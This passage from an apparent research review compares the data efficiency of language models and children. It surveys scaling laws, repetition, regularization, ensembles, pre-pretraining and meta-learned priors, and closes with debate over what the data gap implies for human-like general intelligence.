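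The experiments are also weak evidence about networks that are very large for their data. The biggest had 16 billion parameters, about a six-thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. Among the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, the refitted formula fit poorly only for the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Some large models in that group had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models trained with similar computation. The calculation assumes an infinite network, which would have zero tokens per parameter, so it relies on the formula where it fits worst. Since those large models did unusually badly, increasing size could reduce the data needed by less than eightfold unless the training changes too.

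The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the effects of size and data add independently. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula in which they affect each other. In two tests on one set of runs, it predicted the losses of networks larger than those it was fitted to with a third to a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's error. It was not more accurate in every such comparison, and greater accuracy doesn't necessarily imply a larger reduction in the data needed. Still, Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't change the result applies only if the size and data terms are independent.

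By contrast, small errors in the original data hardly matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three sets of the models' parameter counts, which differ by up to 15 per cent, and found that the choice of set barely changed the constants or the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

### Reading the same text more than once

Developers have a practical reason to look for methods that save data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computation used for pre-training quadruples every year. If that continues, developers will have more computation than they can use on fresh text.

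The simplest way to use extra computation to reduce the data a network needs is to train on the same text more than once. Gradient descent takes small steps, so one pass leaves much of the text's information unused, and a second pass can pick up some of it. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law for repeated training and found that the first four or so passes are nearly as good as training on new text. A developer can therefore manage with little more than a quarter of the text.

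More repetition eventually causes overfitting, in which the network memorizes accidents of wording instead of learning patterns that would help with new text. Muennighoff's law implies that the loss keeps falling with more repetition, but Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 paper acknowledged this discrepancy and left out most of the runs that overfitted.

Kim and colleagues trained their models on only 200 million tokens, about 1.5 times the number of words a 13-year-old has encountered. They compared each method with a standard recipe, after tuning that recipe's number of epochs and parameters. Making the network larger helped the standard recipe only up to a point. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though each was trained for its own best number of epochs.

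### Stronger regularization

Regularization is anything that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its data. The usual method is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero, so the network retains patterns that recur in the data but not those that occur only once.

Most developers use a weight decay of 0.1, a value inherited from GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that their largest networks needed 3.2, over 30 times as much. With this change, bigger networks were always better, up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is 140 times the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens. The losses fitted a simple formula, with $N$ in billions of parameters:

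$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

The standard recipe had reached a loss of 3.75 at best. To express the improvement as a saving of data, Kim and colleagues worked out how many tokens the standard recipe would have needed to reach the improved loss. It would have needed 2.09 times as many to match the 1.4-billion-parameter network and, if the formula holds, 2.29 times as many to match an infinitely large one.

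This result partly supports the argument from brain size, because better regularization allows a network to be far larger than its data would normally permit. But an exponent close to 1 means that doubling the network roughly halves the remaining benefit of size. At 1.4 billion parameters, making the network larger can lower the loss by only about another 0.04, so growing it to the size of a brain would achieve almost nothing. The saving is smaller than the Chinchilla formula's partly because the comparison starts from a recipe that already repeats the text and uses a large network.

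### Averaging several networks

Training several smaller networks and averaging their predictions saves more data than training one big network. Each network in such an ensemble starts from different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order.

Kim and colleagues explain the advantage with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. Suppose a picture of a car shows wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of these is usually enough to identify it. A single network tends to learn only one of these clues, because that is enough to classify the training pictures correctly. Networks that start with different weights learn different clues, so averaging their predictions uses them all. Averaging three networks of 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than the formula predicts for a single regularized network of infinite size.

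An ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each achieved a result that would otherwise have taken 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that infinitely many networks of infinite size would reduce the text needed by a factor of 5.17. Unlike the first figure, which was measured, this one comes from a curve fitted to the results of another fitted curve.

Ensembles take a lot of computation to run, since each network has to process every input. To avoid this, the researchers had an ensemble of eight networks write new text, then trained a single network of 300 million parameters on a mix of the original and new text. The single network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. This method, called distillation, helped even when the new text came from a single network no larger than the one being trained.

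A student can learn more than its teacher did from the same 200 million tokens because the teacher's training didn't extract all the information in them. An ideal learner would gain nothing from a teacher trained on the same data, but training the student gives gradient descent another chance to extract what it missed. Allen-Zhu and Li think the student in effect combines the teacher's clues with those it finds itself.

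Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on a similar effect. A model learns from pairs of related documents to write a companion to a given document, which then serves as extra training text. This method also adds no outside information, but the new documents make connections between texts explicit. Ordinary training could easily miss these connections because it treats each document separately.

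The largest data saving that Kim and colleagues report, 17.5-fold by their count, came from further training on mathematics. They trained Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained with another team's recipe on all 73 billion tokens.

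But the recipe for the 73-billion-token run wasn't tuned in the same way. On the 4 billion tokens, the other team's settings scored 30.6. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the score to 34.5, repeating the text raised it to 35.8, and ensembling added the rest. Well over a third of the improvement came from the smaller batches, which would need no extra data or computation in the larger run either. With them, the 73-billion-token model would probably have scored higher, and the saving in data would have been smaller.

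### The Slowrun record

Q Labs, an AI research group, runs a contest called *NanoGPT Slowrun*, in which everyone trains a network on the same 100 million tokens of web text and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Its main form sets no limit on time or computation, unlike a speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a network to a set level as fast as possible. The text is about 75 million words long, which is somewhat fewer words than a 13-year-old has encountered.

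Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion.

By June the figure had risen to about 12.9. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, looked for a way to produce a large and varied ensemble with less computation. Training each network from scratch is wasteful because every network must first learn the same basics. Instead, they trained a network in two-epoch cycles and saved a copy at the end of each cycle. Each cycle begins with large steps and little weight decay, which move the network away from its previous solution. It ends with small steps and strong weight decay, so that the network settles into a different solution. Two training runs of 64 cycles each produce 128 copies.

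After the first few cycles, each copy also learns from the one before it. Suppose the next word in the text is "cup". In ordinary training, the network learns only that "cup" was right. But the previous copy might give "cup" a probability of 50 per cent, "mug" 30 per cent and "glass" 10 per cent, and from these numbers the new copy also learns that the three words are alike.

Finally, the program calculates how much weight each copy should get in the average, by testing combinations on text that none of them trained on. Some copies get a large weight although they predict poorly by themselves, because they are right where the others are wrong. (Strictly speaking, this text is extra data, but it is used to set only one number per copy.)

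| Method | Total epochs | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate networks | 256 | 3.048 | about 10-fold |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12-fold |
| q0, longer run | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9-fold |

With q0, 56 epochs matched the result of 256 epochs with the eight separate networks. Almost four times as much training then raised the data saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. The improvement also appeared on three simple tests of science and everyday reasoning, where the average score corresponded to a 16-fold saving.

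Mandal and colleagues took the idea from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal in which a learner considers every possible explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can do that, but an ensemble is a small step toward it. Gradient descent falls far short of this ideal, but the Slowrun shows that more computation can make up part of the shortfall, reducing the data needed by at least a factor of ten or so at this scale.

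The saving is only in distinct text. Counting repeats, the q0 networks read 96 billion tokens over 960 epochs, about 720 times as many words as a 13-year-old has met. The repeats don't matter to a company that is short of text, but in comparisons with children, both the amount of distinct text and the total read matter. Measured by the total, the q0 networks are less efficient than ordinary models that read fresh text once.

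Children may make up for having little data by thinking about it more. The 960 epochs took about $10^{21}$ operations, a thousandth of Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime. So the Slowrun hasn't yet given a network as much computation as a brain may use on a similar number of words. But since the last fourfold increase helped so little, a thousandfold increase with the same method probably wouldn't close the gap.

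### Using the same layers again

Extra computation can be used to make more passes over the text or to process each token for longer. Longer processing usually requires more layers, which add parameters and make overfitting easier. A recursive transformer avoids adding parameters by using one layer many times, feeding its output back in as its next input.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* first measured how large an ordinary network should be when trained on 10 to 100 million words, and found that the best size depended on the test. Grammar scores soon stopped improving as networks grew, while scores for knowledge about concepts, such as which properties an animal has, kept rising up to much larger sizes. The paper suggests that such knowledge takes more memory. With the smallest training collections, scores on some tests fell once the network passed a certain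 size, even though it continued to fit its training text more closely.

Trained on about 10 million words, a recursive network with 28 million parameters averaged 46.2 on three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary network. The recursive network did best when it used its layer 16 times, and slightly worse with more repetitions. Trained on 100 million words, a recursive network with 404 million parameters had a higher average score than an ordinary one with 1.2 billion, but used much more computation.

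These gains are modest, and the paper doesn't estimate how much data they would save. They bring recursive networks roughly level with recent BabyLM winners. Recursion keeps the number of parameters down, whereas Kim and colleagues keep the network too large for its data and use heavy weight decay to prevent overfitting. It isn't clear that one network would benefit fully from both methods.

### Gwern's proposal

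All of these methods start from ordinary training and improve on it. Gwern suspects that ordinary training leads to the wrong kind of solution, and that brains reach a better one because they are so large. He proposes training an enormous network in very large steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection of data, but nobody has tested this.

The step size matters because a network can fit its training data in many ways, and a small change in the parameters ruins some of these solutions. Large steps throw the network out of the fragile solutions and may land it in one that tolerates changes and works on new data. Gwern calls this catapulting. He also relies on two known effects, double descent and grokking. In double descent, networks that are somewhat too large for their data do worse on new examples, but much larger ones do better again. In grokking, a network suddenly begins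 to get new examples right long after it has memorized its training examples.

Gwern describes the difference between models and people as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Variance is error that depends on which examples the learner saw, and bias is error that would remain whichever examples it saw. He thinks language models keep variance low and brains keep bias low. A catapulted network would perform poorly for most of its training and remember few facts, but end up with a much more general understanding. That would explain why children say many strange things, forget their early years and know far less than a language model, yet grow into adults who make fewer senseless mistakes.

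Gwern's explanation covers a great deal, but so far he has only fitted it to facts he already knew. He proposes to test it by training networks of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, then giving them arithmetic, small pictures, and examples designed to fool a network. The computation wouldn't be prohibitive. Training a network of 5 trillion parameters on one pass over a 13-year-old's 133 million tokens would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about an eightieth of what training GPT-3 took. The network would need a very large amount of memory, though.

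Existing experiments give the proposal mixed support. Q0, which has the best Slowrun result so far, also combines an oversized network with repeated bursts of large steps. But its advantage comes largely from averaging many solutions, whereas Gwern expects one network to find a single good solution. When Kim and colleagues tuned the step size, their two larger networks did best with steps a third the size of those that worked best for the two smaller ones, which is the opposite of what catapulting would suggest. Their largest network was thousands of times smaller than the ones Gwern has in mind, so this is weak evidence against his proposal.

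### The savings beside the gap

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets about 110,000 times as much text as a person does by age 13. The last column below divides this ratio by each saving, assuming the saving applies in full to a model of that size.

| Method | Where the saving comes from | Saving | Extra computation | Gap that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | Measured on 200 million tokens | 2.1-fold | Larger network | 53,000 |
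| Ensemble of five such networks | Measured on 200 million tokens | 3.75-fold | Five networks to train and run | 29,000 |
| Four epochs | Earlier experiments with repeated text | almost 4-fold | None compared with fresh text | 28,000 |
| Unlimited ensembles of unlimited networks | Extrapolated from 200 million tokens | 5.2-fold | Unlimited | 21,000 |
| Unlimited size, single pass | Chinchilla formula | 7- to 8.5-fold | Unlimited | 13,000 to 15,000 |
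| q0, 960 epochs | Measured on 100 million tokens | 12.9-fold | At least 74 times, for a network of the same size | 8,500 |

The 74 comes from dividing the 96 billion tokens that the networks read by the 1.29 billion fresh tokens that the run is worth.

The savings should not be multiplied together, because some of them overlap. The 12.9-fold saving from q0 already includes the effects of repetition, strong weight decay, a large network and ensembling, so multiplying it by the others would count the same improvement twice. The methods also interfere with one another. Kim and colleagues found that networks meant for an ensemble should have about half the weight decay and twice as many epochs as a network used alone. Even multiplying q0's saving by the largest one from the Chinchilla formula would give a 110-fold saving, which leaves a thousandfold gap.

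It is also uncertain whether the savings carry over to large amounts of text. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict that the saving stays about the same at any scale. But 15 trillion tokens is over 9,000 times the largest amount they tried. The prediction also requires every recipe to approach the same loss as data increase. Their curves level off at losses between 1.89 and 1.96, and if that difference is real, the saving would eventually grow without limit or vanish, depending on which recipe has the lower value. When they trained an already pre-trained model on mathematics, extra weight decay didn't help.

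Even if the data saving did carry over, the computation would be a problem. To match training on 15 trillion tokens, q0 would need about 1.2 trillion. At the Slowrun's 18 parameters per token, the network would have 21 trillion parameters, and training it for 960 epochs would take about $1.4 \times 10^{29}$ operations. Training the largest Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens of mostly fresh text took roughly 1/3,700 as many operations.

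## Building in what evolution might have supplied

Repetition, size and ensembles help a network learn more from the same text, but the network still starts from random parameters. If people learn quickly because of an inherited prior, a network that starts with a suitable prior should need less text. EMPA, the game-playing program with built-in knowledge of objects, seems to support this. Byrnes objected that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system, so it provides no evidence about why such systems need so much data. Another commenter in the same LessWrong discussion replied that if known learning methods match people once they have good priors, much of people's speed must come from priors too. Researchers have since tested the idea on neural networks by changing their starting state and measuring how far $n$ falls.

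### An artificial outer loop

Meta-learning uses many training runs to find a starting state from which a network learns new tasks quickly. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used it to give a network a preference for simple languages. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A program made up such languages at random by combining a few basic operations, and it produced short rules more often than long ones. Each round of meta-learning then had four steps:

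1. The program makes up a language and generates two sets of strings from it.
2. A copy of the network trains on the first set.
3. The copy takes a test on the second set.
4. Gradient descent changes the original network so that a new copy would have done better on the test, and the old copy is thrown away.

In its simplest form, with a single training step for the copy, the method is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{train}}(\theta)}{\partial \theta} \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \mu \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}(\theta')}{\partial \theta}$$

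where $\theta$ stands for the original's parameters, $\theta'$ for the copy's, and $\eta$ and $\mu$ are step sizes. The rounds are the outer loop, and each copy's training is an inner loop. As in evolution, only the improved starting state goes on to the next round, but here gradient descent improves it instead of selection.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 formal languages that they had kept out of the meta-learning. It needed nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program built for such languages. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian program.

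They then trained both networks on English, using 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children. They measured the loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The meta-trained network reached 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. With half the text, the figures were 22.7 and 23.4. From how much the ordinary network improved when the text doubled, we can estimate that meta-training helped about as much as adding 13 per cent more text to half the collection, but only as much as adding 2 per cent to all of it.

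The advantage was larger for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text, with meta-learning lowering the perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. On grammar tests, the network mainly improved at sentences that repeat a structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". That makes sense, because repetition was one of the basic operations in the artificial languages. When McCoy and Griffiths left out these sentences, the networks with and without meta-learning scored almost the same on one set of tests.

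The artificial languages had at most ten symbols, while the English text had a vocabulary of 17,096, so the network may have had to unlearn a good deal. The method also worked less well with transformers, which large language models use, than with LSTMs, an older design. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) used the same approach to help a network learn concepts from few examples.

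### A prior that wears off

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that the network has acquired a Bayesian prior. In Bayesian learning, the prior continues to count against unlikely hypotheses however long the learner studies the data. Meta-learning only moves the network to a better starting point, and ordinary training can then move it away.

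McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network got worse on strings it hadn't seen. They also criticize the original test for covering only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which were in the training data. In a language where some number of As must be followed by the same number of Bs, the network trained on 1,000 strings correctly predicted the end of the string for up to 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works for any number.

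But the same network, trained on ten strings with no more than four As in a row, got the ending right for strings with up to 51 As. That is a lot to learn from ten examples, even if it falls short of the exact rule. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) offer an explanation that fits both results. They think meta-learning gives the network useful circuits, such as a counter, rather than a general preference for simple rules. A counter in a neural network may well lose accuracy at large numbers.

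The review *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the starting parameters found by this method as a learned prior, citing a mathematical equivalence with Bayesian inference. Well and colleagues reply that the proof covers only a simple kind of linear model. Good starting parameters are still a prior in the broad sense, but their effect can fade with further training. Children hear the same sentences for years without their grammar getting worse, so whatever evolution gave them must be more durable.

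### Brackets and cellular automata

A less computationally demanding way to change the starting state is pre-pretraining, in which researchers train a network briefly on made-up data before its ordinary pre-training. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing partner, possibly much later. To predict such strings, a network has to keep track of which brackets are still open, much as a reader has to remember the subject of a sentence until reaching the verb.

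Hu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network on 30 million bracket tokens and then on English. It needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the loss that an ordinary network reached after 1.63 billion, a 1.5-fold reduction. In smaller networks, training on too many brackets worsened performance on English, as did training on random strings. Strings that only imitated which symbols tend to follow each other helped less than real bracket strings, so the rule for matching brackets seems to matter.

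Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used richer data in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together at each step, according to the states of their neighbours. In a *neural* cellular automaton, a small network calculates the changes. Lee and colleagues used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell, and gave the network new random parameters for every sequence. Each sequence therefore followed a different rule, which the language model had to infer from the earlier grids to predict the next ones.

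Lee and colleagues tested networks with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. After training on 164 million automaton tokens, the networks reached an ordinary network's final perplexity with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens in total, and usually ended with a perplexity 4 to 6 per cent lower. Starting with automata also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, almost ten times as much data. The researchers suggest that a network starting on text first learns short, local patterns, while training on automata requires it to infer rules from the beginning.

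Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, report an even larger reduction in training data when networks train first on data generated by formal languages and simple algorithms. This first phase was only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent as long as the main training, yet the networks then reached the same loss with 55 per cent of the usual web text, 67 per cent of the usual computer code or 86 per cent of the usual mathematics.

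### The gains under a better baseline

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) makes these savings look less secure. The researchers repeated one of the automata experiments and got a similar result, a perplexity 5.4 per cent lower. They then made the random starting values of the parameters that represent each token 50 times smaller. This improved the ordinary network by 9.0 per cent, and automata no longer gave any advantage. They didn't look for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, but a better amount would have had to produce a gain where the tested amount produced none.

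The comparison between automata and ordinary text may also have put text at a disadvantage. Earlier experiments ran the text control as two separate phases and reset part of the training program between them. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset makes text training end with a higher loss.

We can also tell from the size of the original gain that the automata can't mainly have supplied information. A perplexity 5.4 per cent lower means a loss 0.08 bits per token lower. If the network had kept that lead throughout its 9 billion tokens of text, the total would be

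$$0.08 \times 9 \times 10^{9} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{8} \text{ bits} \approx 90 \text{ megabytes}$$

As with the genome, an ideal learner that lacked the program that generates the automata and trains a network on them would have a total disadvantage no greater than the program's length. If the program is 100 kilobytes long, it could give an ideal learner a lead of 0.08 bits per token for only 10 million tokens. Nearly all the gain must therefore come from compensating for weaknesses in gradient descent, which is presumably why better random numbers could produce the gain instead.

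Some benefit remained in the re-test. With only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, a network with 336 million parameters still did better if it trained on brackets or automata first, even when Stern and colleagues chose the best starting parameters for every method. With a billion tokens, the advantage disappeared. They also ran tests in which training on the made-up data counted towards a fixed amount of computation, and in those tests it never beat ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, using the computation to read the text again worked better.

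The fixed budget is the fairer test for a company, but the other test is better for explaining children, because a child doesn't have to repeat the work evolution has already done. The benefit also held at a hundred million tokens, which is close to what a child hears and so is where it matters most for the inheritance hypothesis. However, the benefit was small. For a network trained on 50 million tokens, brackets raised the average score on 22 tests from 0.024 to 0.032.

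Larger experiments have given mixed results on whether any benefit lasts. Stern and colleagues found no lasting benefit for an 881-million-parameter network trained on 50 billion tokens. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained networks with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and tested them on ten benchmarks. Brackets raised the average score by at least 0.6 percentage points in 9 of 12 combinations of network size and training text, and the mean gain across those nine was 1.6 points. At 3 billion parameters, brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens. But Yamaguchi and colleagues used only one method of setting the starting parameters, so a better method might have given the same gain without brackets.

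Loss may also be too coarse a measure. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes small language models that spent 1 per cent of their training tokens on manipulating a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. Their perplexity hardly changed, but their scores on questions that require combining several facts rose by up to 3.9 points. Replacing the stack with a queue, where the first item added comes off first, did not produce the same gains.

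### Which parts of the network carry the benefit

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. Lee and colleagues tested which kind matters by replacing some of the network's parameters with random ones after training it on automata and before training it on text. Replacing the attention layers hurt performance most. For web text, replacing the feed-forward layers helped, presumably because they had learned things that were true only of automata. Jiang and colleagues, however, found useful structure in both kinds of layer, and found that the feed-forward layers were important for language. The two studies used different made-up data, which may explain the disagreement.

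The network's attention layers consist of many separate units called heads. Hu and colleagues found the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, then trained the network on English. It did better on English with only those heads working than with only a random half of the heads, so it was still using what it had developed for brackets.

Hu and colleagues took this as a head start on grammar, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent link between better grammar scores and better results elsewhere. The gains appeared only with made-up data that improved the network's ability to retrieve words from much earlier in the text. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that retrieval matters. Some heads look back to where the current token last appeared, which is a first step in continuing a pattern, and the automaton-trained networks had 22 times as many of these as random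 networks did. Researchers think such heads are important for in-context learning, a general skill that is quite different from the innate grammar Chomsky proposed.

Stern and colleagues doubt that the network retains much. Its predictions of brackets, automata and code got worse as soon as training switched to English. Mixing a little of this data into every batch preserved the skill but didn't significantly improve the network's English. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, by contrast, reports that mixing worked far less well than a separate first phase. A network can forget how to predict brackets and still use the same heads for something else, so the forgetting is only weak evidence that the benefit has gone.

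### Searching for the learning rule

These experiments all leave the learning rule and the loss unchanged. Other researchers have used an outer loop to search for the rule itself. In 2022 a team at Google presented VeLO, a network that calculates the parameter changes for other networks. They trained it with an evolution-like method that tries random variations. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, the equivalent of running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month. VeLO trained many small networks as well as carefully tuned standard methods did, but it was less reliable on networks much larger than those used in its training.

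A year later, another Google team let short programs mutate and compete, and found a rule called Lion. For some image-recognition networks, it reduced pre-training computation by up to a factor of five. For language models, it was about as good as the usual rule or slightly better. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used meta-learning to find a rule for reinforcement learning that beat the existing ones on Atari games. The search took about 600 million steps of play in each of 57 games, or 34 billion in total.

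None of these rules reduced the data needed for language training by close to a hundredfold. Their inventors mostly wanted faster or better training, though a network that learns in fewer steps also needs less text if it trains on each text only once. The searches also take a lot of computation, as one would expect from Byrnes's argument for hand-written learning algorithms.

People can also build assumptions into a network's design. In his interview with Patel, Marblestone mentions a project based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas. It aims to make vision systems that need less training because they assume from the start that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. The language experiments above all used ordinary next-token prediction, so they did not test the specialized loss functions that Marblestone thinks matter most.

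### Two ways to read the results

| What came first | What the network learned next | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning (McCoy and Griffiths) | Artificial languages | about 10-fold |
| The same | 4.25 million words of English | 1.13-fold |
| The same | 8.5 million words of English | 1.02-fold |
| Brackets (Hu and colleagues) | Web text | 1.5-fold |
| Automata (Lee and colleagues) | Web text, mathematics or code | 1.3- to 1.6-fold |
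| Simple algorithms (Jiang and colleagues) | Web text | 1.8-fold |
| Brackets or automata, best starting parameters (Stern and colleagues) | A billion tokens of web text | none |

Earlier training saves a lot of data when the new task closely resembles it, but only a modest amount for language in general. Even a 1.8-fold saving would only reduce the data gap between a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and a 13-year-old from 110,000-fold to about 60,000-fold.

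One possible explanation is that nobody has found the right prior yet. Researchers have tried only a few kinds of made-up data, and a change as small as replacing a stack with a queue can remove the benefit. Hernandez and colleagues found in their Python experiments that a better starting state can save far more when data are scarce. The network that gained several hundredfold or more had 40 million parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 80 megabytes, about a tenth of what the genome can hold. So a starting state small enough to fit in the genome could save a great deal of data if it contained the right information.

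The other reading is that starting parameters aren't the main reason people learn from less data. The made-up data seem to teach general skills that networks soon pick up from text anyway, which would explain why the benefit shrinks as the amount of text grows. The human advantage would then have to come from something these experiments didn't change, such as the learning rule or the loss, both of which evolution could still have supplied, or the way children interact with other people.

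An experiment with real languages could help decide between them. Researchers could train a network on dozens of languages, excluding Finnish and its relatives, and compress the network to the size of the functional genome, as Shuvaev and colleagues did with smaller networks. They would then give the rebuilt network 100 million words of Finnish and compare its grammar with that of a well-tuned network that started from random parameters. Testing grammar would reduce the rebuilt network's advantage from facts that no child is born knowing.

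If the compressed network needed a hundredth as much Finnish, a prior that fits in the genome could explain much of the gap, and brackets and automata would have been poor substitutes for that prior. If only the uncompressed network needed that much less, the useful knowledge might be too large to inherit, or the compression method might not be good enough. If neither did, better starting parameters would be unlikely to explain how children learn grammar from so little data.

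## Judging whether current training can reach human-like general intelligence

People who talk about human-like general intelligence may have either of two targets in mind. One is a system that can do most of the jobs people do. The other is a system that learns new things as people do. With $n(T, e, S)$ as the number of examples a learner needs, the two targets are:

$$\text{work: } e_{\text{network}}(T) \le e_{\text{person}}(T) \text{ at any } n \qquad\qquad \text{learning: } n_{\text{network}}(T) \le n_{\text{person}}(T) \text{ for a new } T$$

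A program trained on ten million tax returns may fill them in as well as an accountant, and for that task it has reached the first target. When the law changes, the accountant reads the new rules and perhaps a dozen worked examples. If the program needs another million returns, it misses the second target, and nobody will have that many under the new law for the first few months.

The targets overlap because most jobs involve some learning. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that how much learning jobs require is a question about jobs, not AI. People hold four positions on what the data gap implies, and some of their disagreements arise only because they have different targets in mind.

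### A missing principle

Ilya Sutskever thinks models need so many examples because they generalize much worse than people. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. This would explain why a model can excel in a programming contest but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He expects current methods to keep improving without producing a system that learns like a person, and guessed that such a system was five to 20 years away.

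Patel reaches a similar conclusion from the scaling laws. Since even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, he infers that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether." In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss due to limited data is $B/D^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ at 0.37. For this loss to be the same with a 13-year-old's 133 million tokens as with a model's 15 trillion, $B$ would have to be about 70 times smaller, or $\beta$ would have to be 0.59. An exponent of 0.59 isn't outlandish, since the exponent is 1 when a statistician already knows the form of the answer and has only a few numbers to estimate, such as the bias of a coin.

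However, the calculation assumes that people belong somewhere on this curve. The curve measures how well a learner predicts the next token, and according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, did this better than people. No amount of reading would get a person to the loss of a current model. People's advantage is in what they can do with a language after little exposure to it, which the scaling laws don't measure.

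The best evidence against a missing principle comes from comparisons on equal terms, in which Gwern thinks networks do roughly as well as people or animals. One of his examples is learning Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any presence on the internet. With a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its input, Google's Gemini 1.5 translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The comparison involved only one person, though, and translating sentences is only part of knowing a language. In another of his examples, researchers raised newborn chicks in virtual-reality chambers and trained a transformer on simulated video of what the chicks could see. Both the chicks and the transformer learned to recognize an object from new angles.

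Neuroscience hasn't supplied a better principle so far either. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that would be easier for a brain to carry out than backpropagation, the method that calculates each parameter's correction in gradient descent. Gwern points out that on artificial networks, all of them work worse than backpropagation or, at best, about equally well.

So a missing principle would have less to explain than Sutskever's account suggests. A trained model can pick up a language or the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game from very few examples, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Nobody has shown a network that turns a few experiences into a lasting, dependable skill, and Patel finds that adding each new skill of this kind takes enormous resources.

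Bouchard argues that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years because nobody knows how to close the data gap. But not knowing a solution is weak evidence about when one will arrive. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems became a standard part of training the strongest models in little more than a year. However, researchers have known about the data gap for much longer than that and haven't closed it, which is a reason for caution about any forecast of a short timeline. Her conclusion also requires "AGI" to mean the second target. Someone who cares only about the first can accept that the problem is unsolved and still expect machines to take over most office work.

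### An unfair comparison, and the price of what remains

In a LessWrong post, Samuel Knoche disputes most of the data gap. He argues that the usual comparison is between a child with inherited and earlier-learned knowledge, rich senses and a huge brain, and a small network that starts with random parameters. He also argues that researchers already know roughly how to deal with the rest of the gap, using world models, replay, synthetic data and a way to keep learning after release. In his view, companies haven't combined these methods because new text was cheap, which gave them little reason to get more out of each page.

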